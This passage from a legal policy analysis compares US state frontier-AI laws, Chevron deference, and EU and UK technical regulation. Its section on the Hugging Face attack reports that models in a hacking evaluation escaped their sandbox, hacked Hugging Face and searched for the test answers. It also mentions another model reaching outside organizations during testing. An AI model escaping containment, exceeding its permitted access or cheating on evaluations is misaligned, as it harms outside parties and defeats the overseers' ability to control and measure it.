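| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | No |

According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or "evading the control" of its developer or user. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

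California's large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality, because companies must file them every quarter even if nothing has changed.

New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. In September, Spangler (2026) reported that the state's new AI oversight office was getting its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

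California's legislature left its agencies little power to update SB 53. From 2027, the Department of Technology must report each year on whether the threshold of 10^26 operations still makes sense, but only the legislature can change it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an abandoned provision on developers whose models are behind the frontier. If the attorney general had found that these developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the legislature would have received a proposal to address it, but would still have had to pass a new law to cover them.

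This makes the threshold easy to defend in court but hard to keep current. In May 2026, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI put only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below the threshold although federal testers had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

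### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

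SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. New York's definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap, because it includes a loss of control only if that causes death or bodily injury.

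Deference could have made this gap harder to close. If the attorney general had argued that OpenAI should have reported the attack, the company could have cited the Office's narrower reading, and a California court might have given that reading some weight.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

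California is therefore relying on old, general laws for its main action against a frontier developer, even though it has SB 53, a new statute written for frontier AI. The general laws are flexible enough to cover an incident that SB 53 does not. But a judge will have to decide after the harm has occurred, and without a regulation that sets the standard, what precautions a developer should have taken.

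Newsom responded with an executive order on 18 September. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the order directed state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to require independent checks of developers, emergency shutdown controls and wider incident reporting. Most of these measures would need new legislation, and a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature votes to treat it as urgent.

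### Why the states acted

The end of deference did not prompt California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047. The bill was already before the legislature when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, and its sponsors did not point to weakened federal agencies. President Biden's executive order on AI was also still in force, so the bill cannot have been a response to President Trump's later deregulation either.

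State officials in California and New York have given reasons for regulating frontier AI that don't depend on how federal courts treat agencies. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and commissioned a report from a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency. On 9 July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also sponsored SB 1047, expanded his SB 53 to follow their advice (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, compared AI safety to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it".

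Congress's failure to act is a better explanation. CSIS says states introduced their bills "in the absence of a federal AI framework". Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the federal government was the better regulator, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law. Faster progress in AI probably explains more of the timing than Congress's inaction does, because Congress had been inactive on AI for years before any state tried to regulate frontier models.

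The Trump administration's choices also mattered. Most state bills take their threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. If the federal reporting rule had survived, states would have had less reason to create their own. Federal opposition did not stop the states. New York's senate passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the act in December, the same month Trump issued an order against such laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

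*Loper Bright* will make it harder for a future president to base federal rules for frontier AI on old statutes. Unless Congress acts, state laws could therefore remain the main binding rules for longer than they would have under *Chevron*.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but members have since proposed narrower ways for federal law to displace state law (preemption), such as the three-year bar in the June 2026 draft bill.

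Reduced deference also makes it harder for a federal agency to override state law without a new statute. Like the FCC with section 253, the agency now has to show that the best reading of its existing statute gives it that power. If the Department of Commerce issued light testing rules and declared that they replaced SB 53, California could sue, and the court would decide for itself whether any statute let the department do that. Independent review therefore protects strict state laws from a deregulating agency, in addition to protecting companies from strict federal regulation.

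Reduced deference does not protect states from Congress, which can preempt their laws directly. If it did so, courts would have to decide how much state law the statute displaced, without having to accept an agency's view.

### Whether states can govern catastrophic risk

States have been faster than Congress. California's legislature and governor took less than three months to turn Wiener's expanded bill into law, and it took effect three months later. Acting quickly can lead to mistakes, such as the gap in the reporting duty, but a state can also correct them sooner than a divided Congress can.

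States can also try different rules and compare the results. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers under a law that starts in 2027, whereas lawmakers in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills. If the audits uncover problems that published safety plans miss, Congress will have evidence for requiring them nationally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 partly as a way to produce such evidence, since policymakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or may wait too long.

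The federal government has information and powers that no state has. Its testing centre has agreements to examine models from five leading developers before release. On 12 June 2026 federal officials used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. State officials have no comparable power over exports, and they lack routine access to classified intelligence, which they might need to judge whether a model would help a foreign weapons programme. These advantages are a strong reason to prefer a federal regulator. But federal officials have so far made testing voluntary, so for now developers would mostly have no binding duties without state laws.

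Catastrophic risk also crosses borders. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited by Mission Local. Wiener acknowledges that anyone can download and modify many open models, some of them developed overseas. A state can fine a company that does business within its borders, but it can do little about a dangerous model that people elsewhere have already copied.

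Differences between state laws matter less while the laws mainly require disclosure. A developer can satisfy both California and New York by reporting imminent threats to life within 24 hours and other critical safety incidents within 72. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which could give the three states' rules national effect. People in the other 47 states would benefit from those rules but have no vote on them. The differences would matter more if states began to control the models themselves. Hochul has said New York could require an AI "kill switch", and a developer could not easily build one that worked differently in each state.

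States with small offices will also need to share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help other states learn of a danger reported in New York, but they would still depend on a requirement that developers report it.

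## How EU and UK courts treat technical regulators

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a rule like Chevron deference, yet both regulate technology through expert officials whose decisions companies can challenge in court. Their experience helps test the claim that agencies need deference on questions of law to govern AI. Unlike Congress, the EU has also passed a statute on the most capable models, which officials can already enforce.

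### The EU's manifest-error standard

The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies many EU laws itself. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges decide for themselves what EU law means. When a decision depends on a complex economic or technical assessment, though, they usually ask only whether the Commission made a "manifest error", followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons. *Understanding Limits of Judicial Review in CL* (2014), on competition law, explains that such assessments sometimes have no right or wrong answer, in which case the choice belongs to the Commission.

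The procedural part of this test can be demanding, as in a 1991 case about a microscope. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import the microscope from Japan without paying customs duty, which the law allowed only if no European company made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused the exemption. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission needed latitude in such technical evaluations. But this latitude made the university's procedural rights more important, according to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal research site. The Commission had to examine the case "carefully and impartially", hear the university's views and give adequate reasons. The Court held the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had not been able to put its case to them, and the Commission had barely explained its decision.

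*Pfizer*, decided in 2002, is closer to the problem of frontier AI because it concerned a danger that scientists could not yet measure. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. According to *Precautionary principle*, an article on the ruling, authorities must get a scientific risk assessment before taking precautionary action, but if the data are too thin for a full assessment, they can act on the best data available. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims and let the Council depart from the committee's advice because the Council had given its own scientific reasons (UNEP, 2002).

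*Tetra Laval* shows the limits of that latitude. The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the leading maker of carton drinks packaging, and Sidel, which made equipment for plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic bottle equipment. According to another summary on Lexploria, judges must check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and includes everything needed to assess a complex situation. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the Commission lost its final appeal because its evidence was insufficient.

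If the Commission took an AI model off the market, it would rely on *Pfizer* in court and the developer would rely on *Tetra Laval*. *Pfizer* seems the better fit for a threat to public safety, but the Commission would still need a serious risk assessment and could not act on speculation.

### What the Commission may decide under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

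The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It could do so, for example, if a developer used better methods to match a leading model with only 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission says it may consider capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. If the developer sued, the court would decide for itself what "high impact capabilities" means, but would probably review the Commission's technical evaluation of the model only for manifest error.

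*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how European Commission officials must conduct such evaluations. They may demand a model's weights, its source code and any access the developer gives its own employees, and may tell the developer to stop logging their tests. When they appoint outside experts, they must check whether the experts had contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. These rules resemble the safeguards in the microscope case, so the Commission should be harder to defeat in court if it follows them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it provisionally finds that the developer broke the law.

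Judges have more power over fines. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. By contrast, the Court can annul an order to withdraw a model but cannot replace it with an order of its own.

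### A power to update that the Commission has not used

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. It does so through a delegated act, which can change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators of a model's capabilities, and update the criteria for designating models below the threshold. It may raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let American officials only raise it.

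The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to show that their models did not belong in the class. By February 2026 the review was a priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The official text of late July still set it at 10^25.

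Courts have not caused this delay, because the Commission has express power to change the threshold and no court has stopped it from doing so. Officials may hesitate because any new threshold would help some companies and burden others, or because developers want one they can plan around.

The EU has been quicker to change the Act itself. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and the EU published the final version in July 2024. Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment in May 2026, about six months after the Commission proposed it. But the amendment mainly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products, with some rules delayed until August 2028. This was partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.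 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". Later in August, the Commission sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

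OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention, over the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

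The main legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

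If the Commission fined either company and the dispute reached court, the judges would decide the scope of the research exemption themselves, even if the Commission's reading was reasonable. If they found that the exemption covers the tests, the Commission would lose despite any evidence of careless containment, just as the American rule on laboratory tests failed in court despite evidence of harm. If the Act does apply, the Commission would have more latitude in judging whether the company's precautions were good enough.

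That latitude depends on the Commission having the necessary expertise. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that forty of the office's staff work on AI safety. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A developer could cite the microscope case if officials without the right knowledge evaluated its model.

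### How UK courts treat expert regulators

British courts also decide questions of law themselves. Since the House of Lords decided *Anisminic* in December 1968, they have treated almost any legal error by a public body as a reason to set its decision aside. But they accept that rational people can disagree about how to apply an imprecise statutory term.

The leading case is *R v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), which concerned a merger of bus companies. The Commission could investigate a merger only if it affected "a substantial part of the United Kingdom". The area it looked at, around South Yorkshire, had less than 2 percent of the country's land and little more than 3 percent of its people. The main bus company argued that this was not substantial, and two lower courts agreed, but the House of Lords sided with the Commission. Lord Mustill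 first decided that "substantial" meant large or important enough to be worth investigating. Because that test was still imprecise, the court would overrule the Commission's conclusion only if it was irrational.

This is closer to delegated discretion under a flexible standard than to Chevron deference. Under the earlier clause banning the release of "an unsafe AI model", a British court would decide whether "unsafe" can cover deliberate misuse. If so, the court would probably accept any rational judgment by the regulator that a particular model was unsafe.

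The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over the old commission's work, has faced both kinds of dispute with technology companies. In 2021 it ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, partly because it predicted that Giphy could have become a rival in advertising. Meta challenged the order in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. In 2022 the tribunal accepted the prediction but found that the CMA had unfairly withheld information from Meta. The CMA reconsidered and issued the same order.

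Apple challenged the CMA on a point of law, arguing that it had missed a statutory deadline for opening an investigation into mobile browsers. The tribunal agreed in March 2023, but the Court of Appeal sided with the CMA that November. Both interpreted the statute themselves, so the CMA won without deference, though the litigation delayed its investigation by several months.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA power to set rules for a large technology company that has "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance" in a digital activity. These phrases are about as imprecise as "a substantial part", so the CMA should have similar latitude in applying them. The tribunal reviews most of the CMA's decisions under the Act on ordinary judicial review principles but decides appeals against fines on their merits, much as the EU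 court does. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google's search business. The designation included Google's AI-generated search summaries but left out the Gemini assistant, a choice the CMA can revisit without new legislation.

These powers concern competition, and the UK has been slower to legislate on catastrophic risk. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and the AI Security Institute still relied on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. The British cases therefore involve other technical regulators and don't show how judges would treat a regulator of frontier AI.

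### The three systems compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what a statute means | Courts, which may give an agency's reading *Skidmore* respect | The Court of Justice | Courts |
| How courts review technical judgments | Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Manifest error, procedure and reasons | Rationality and fair procedure, unless the statute allows an appeal on the merits |
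| How the legislature can update the law | Both chambers and usually the president must agree | Parliament and the Council amend the law on a Commission proposal | Parliament passes a new Act, usually with a government majority in the Commons |
| How the executive can update details | Notice-and-comment rulemaking, within the agency's statutory powers | Delegated acts, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Regulations by ministers, where an Act allows them |

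Since *Loper Bright*, US courts have treated questions of law and technical judgment much as EU and UK courts do. This counts against the strongest version of the argument that reduced deference is harmful, which holds that nobody can regulate a fast-moving technology unless courts defer on law. It also gives some support to the view that the wording of statutes matters more than deference, because EU and UK regulators rely heavily on express powers to designate companies or models and to revise the details.

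But we cannot infer from this comparison how much the United States lost when it gave up *Chevron*. The EU and the UK built their regulators without a rule like *Chevron*, while Congress spent forty years writing statutes that courts would read with deference to agencies. The EU and UK legislatures can also correct a court's reading of a law more easily. If EU judges held that the research exemption covers every internal test, the Commission could propose an amendment, and the one adopted in 2026 took about six months. In the United States, neither chamber of Congress has yet voted on the FRONTIER Act.

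There is also little evidence on frontier AI itself. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months and has not fined a developer under these rules, so no court has reviewed such a fine. An early ruling that narrowed the Act could make the European system look much less capable.

The European experience is most relevant to a new American statute that, like the FRONTIER Act, gives officials explicit powers over frontier models. It is much less relevant to an agency trying to apply an old, general statute to AI, because that agency has no equivalent of article 51 to rely on.

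## What the change means for frontier and catastrophic risk

Suppose an American agency orders developers to test each frontier model before release and report the results. The tests check whether the model could break into well-defended computer networks, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The rule also covers AI agents, because a model that can use software tools and work unsupervised may be more dangerous than the same model answering questions. It does not forbid releasing a model that does badly. No federal agency has issued such a rule, and its chances in court would depend on the statute behind it as well as on how much judges defer to the agency.

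### How catastrophic risk differs from other risks

Regulators usually learn from accidents. The highway agency can count crashes of automated cars and look for a pattern, but an AI catastrophe would be rare, perhaps irreversible, and might have no smaller precedents. The agency behind the testing rule would therefore have to defend a prediction, which is a reason to give it latitude. Courts already give agencies a good deal of latitude on scientific predictions, as the Supreme Court did in *Seven County*, and overruling *Chevron* did not change this.

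Irreversible harm also makes it more important that an agency's authority is clear from the start. Courts often suspend a new rule during a lawsuit, based partly on who seems likely to win. If a judge suspends an overtime rule and later upholds it, employers start paying the higher wage late, but a developer may publish a dangerous model's weights while the testing rule is suspended, and upholding the rule afterwards will not get them back. Explicit authority from Congress lowers the chance of a suspension.

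A few companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. To learn how an unreleased model behaves, an agency needs explicit power to demand test results and access, however much courts defer to its interpretations of statutes. Giving agencies discretion without published standards may also make companies less open. After officials forced two models offline in June 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if the government responds with recalls.

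Officials also have to act before the damage occurs. Justice Kagan's argument for deference is persuasive here, since Congress cannot predict which system will become dangerous next. But legislators can already name the main dangers, as New York's did in the RAISE Act. Congress could authorize testing for those dangers now and let an agency decide which systems to test and how. Waiting for an emergency and relying on an old statute is legally risky, because courts are suspicious when officials claim a large new power under a law never used that way before.

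### Federal powers in December 2026

The federal government has no general power to make developers test frontier models. Its testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July with a staff of about 30.

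President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up another voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified measure of how well they can hack. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

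A developer can therefore decline, and the NSA's measure does not cover biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). Those models tend to be less capable than the leading closed ones, but nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded copies.

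The government seems to be keeping the tests voluntary for political reasons. An early draft of the order would have made them mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). In May the White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign an order that already made the tests voluntary, then dropped it after "a few last-minute calls" (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). On 29 September Trump issued another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the administration announced an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials with that preference would probably not issue the testing rule even if *Chevron*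 were still law.

The government could also use its purchasing power to demand test results from any company that wants a federal contract, although this would not reach developers that don't want one. So far the Pentagon has used procurement for a different purpose. Early in 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict the uses of its models. Rasser recounts that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, then barred the Pentagon from dealing with companies that use Anthropic's models.

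### Export controls as an emergency brake

Ten days after the June order, the same administration went much further with a Commerce Department letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Public access to Fable returned after 18 days.

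Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible and thought it fitted a model's weights best. But an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release, because Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. However, the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

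Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive raised a major question. *Loper Bright* may matter less to such a lawsuit than it appears. Courts seldom applied *Chevron* to interpretations like Commerce's, which it adopted in a private letter. "Release" is also a term in Commerce's own regulations, and a separate doctrine still lets courts defer in some cases to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from section 706, on which *Loper Bright* rests, so a challenger has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers.

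Commerce could make dangerous-capability tests a condition of an export licence, but only if access to the model counts as an export, and it would be regulating one company at a time. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative to such private, one-off directives.

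### The 2024 reporting proposal

The Biden administration had tried to get information from developers through a public regulation. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which relied on the Defense Production Act, included a reporting requirement. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry it out, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

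The proposal would have required developers to report each quarter on any plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies with computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, fast enough in theory to train a 10^26-operation model in about twelve days, would also have had to report. Officials would have learned which models were planned, but the proposal would not have required anyone to test them.

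The Bureau published the proposal less than three months after *Loper Bright*, so the decision did not deter it from applying a 1950 statute to frontier models. No court reviewed the proposal. The Bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further. Deference could not have saved it, because the new president did not want it. If Congress had required the reports by statute, Trump could not have cancelled the requirement by revoking an order.

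### The tariff ruling and emergency powers

A president who did want the testing rule might try to impose it under an emergency statute, without waiting for Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court made that riskier on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" or "prohibit" many dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, including imports and exports. Trump had used the Act to put tariffs on goods from all the country's trading partners. The government had collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

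The six justices in the majority agreed that the Act's text did not authorize tariffs. Congress had listed nine verbs in the Act without mentioning tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts observed that no president had used the Act to impose tariffs in half a century, and he refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

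The reasoning that all six shared would not by itself defeat a testing rule under IEEPA, because ordering tests is ordinary regulation, not a tax. The major questions doctrine is a greater threat, because the president would be using an old emergency law in a new way. The Regulatory Review calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling, and only three justices relied on it. But the doctrine may be stronger than that count suggests against a rule on models that Americans release at home. Kavanaugh's exception would not obviously apply, and he, Thomas and Alito all joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, so as many as six justices might demand clear authorization.

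IEEPA also requires that the threat come mainly from abroad, and an amendment protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Act would support a ban on selling model access to a foreign military much better than a general testing rule. *Chevron* would hardly have helped in either dispute, because it did not cover major questions.

### The testing rule under three statutes

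Suppose instead that an agency issues the testing rule after public comment and a developer sues. Consider three statutes the agency might rely on:

- **An old general statute.** In the 1970s Congress let the agency set safety standards for "products" that present "an unreasonable risk of injury".
- **A new statute silent on agents.** Congress requires tests of "frontier models" before release and gives the agency general power to make rules. It does not mention AI agents.
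- **A new statute with a power to define.** Congress requires tests of "covered models, as the agency defines them, including systems built from such models".

The table gives the likely results, judging by how courts have reasoned so far.

| | Under *Chevron* | Under *Loper Bright* | Under the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old general statute | Might win, if the court does not treat the question as major | Probably loses | Serious risk of losing |
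| New statute, silent on agents | Probably wins | Wins on models, uncertain on agents | Small risk, larger if the rule covers many firms |
| New statute, agency defines "covered models" | Almost certainly wins | Probably wins, within limits | Little risk |

Under the old statute, a court would first have to decide whether a model that people use over the internet is a "product" and whether a "risk of injury" includes harm from a criminal who misuses the model. A judge applying *Chevron* could have found both points unclear and accepted the agency's answers as reasonable, but might equally have treated the first national testing rule for AI as a major question and refused to defer. Today the agency must show that its reading is the best one. It could cite the Supreme Court's ruling on ghost guns, though a frontier model is much further from what Congress had in mind. *Loper Bright* therefore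 removed a chance of winning that was already modest.

The end of deference matters most for the new statute that does not mention agents. The developer accepts that it must test the model, but argues that an agent, which combines a model with memory, software tools and instructions, is something else. Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won, because Congress had not addressed the point and it is reasonable to test a model in the form people will use. Under *Loper Bright*, the court decides for itself what "frontier model" covers. The agency can try to persuade the court under *Skidmore*, for instance with evidence that agents complete attacks that the model alone cannot.

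If the agency loses, the developer can test only the model, report a reassuring result and release the agent untested. That would be a serious gap, since hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The major questions doctrine would be a smaller obstacle, because Congress has clearly authorized tests. It could become a larger obstacle if the agency's reading also required tests from thousands of companies that build software on frontier models.

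Under the statute that gives the agency power to define terms, Congress has answered the question about agents and left the agency to draw the rest of the boundary. The agency would still have to stay within the statute's words, as the Federal Communications Commission found when it redefined the telephone network, so it could not call a spreadsheet program a covered model. Within those limits, it could add new systems as the technology changed, and its chances in court would be nearly as good as under *Chevron*.

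### How much delay deference might prevent

A rough calculation can compare the loss of deference with the lack of a statute. Suppose the testing rule takes two years to write. If the agency wins in court, the rule takes effect at the end of those two years. If it loses, the rule never takes effect and a replacement takes three more years. If the agency's chance of winning is *w*, the expected time without a rule is 2 + 3(1 − *w*) years.

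Agencies won 77 percent of cases under *Chevron* and 57 percent in the first fourteen months after *Loper Bright*. If those rates are used as the chance of winning, the expected time is 2.7 years with deference and 3.3 years without it, a difference of about seven months. If the agency has to wait for Congress to pass a statute before it can start, that wait adds to both figures.

| Wait for a statute | Expected years without a rule, 77% win rate | Expected years without a rule, 57% win rate |
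|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 7.7 | 8.3 |

On these figures, Congress could make up for the loss of deference by passing a statute seven months sooner. By December 2026, it had gone almost two and a half years since *Loper Bright* without passing one, about four times as long as that seven-month gain. Wording the statute to give agencies discretion could also help. Agencies won 89 percent of cases where the court found delegated discretion, and that rate would cut the expected time to 2.3 years, less than under *Chevron*. But this comparison overstates the benefit of careful drafting, because judges decided which cases counted as delegating discretion.

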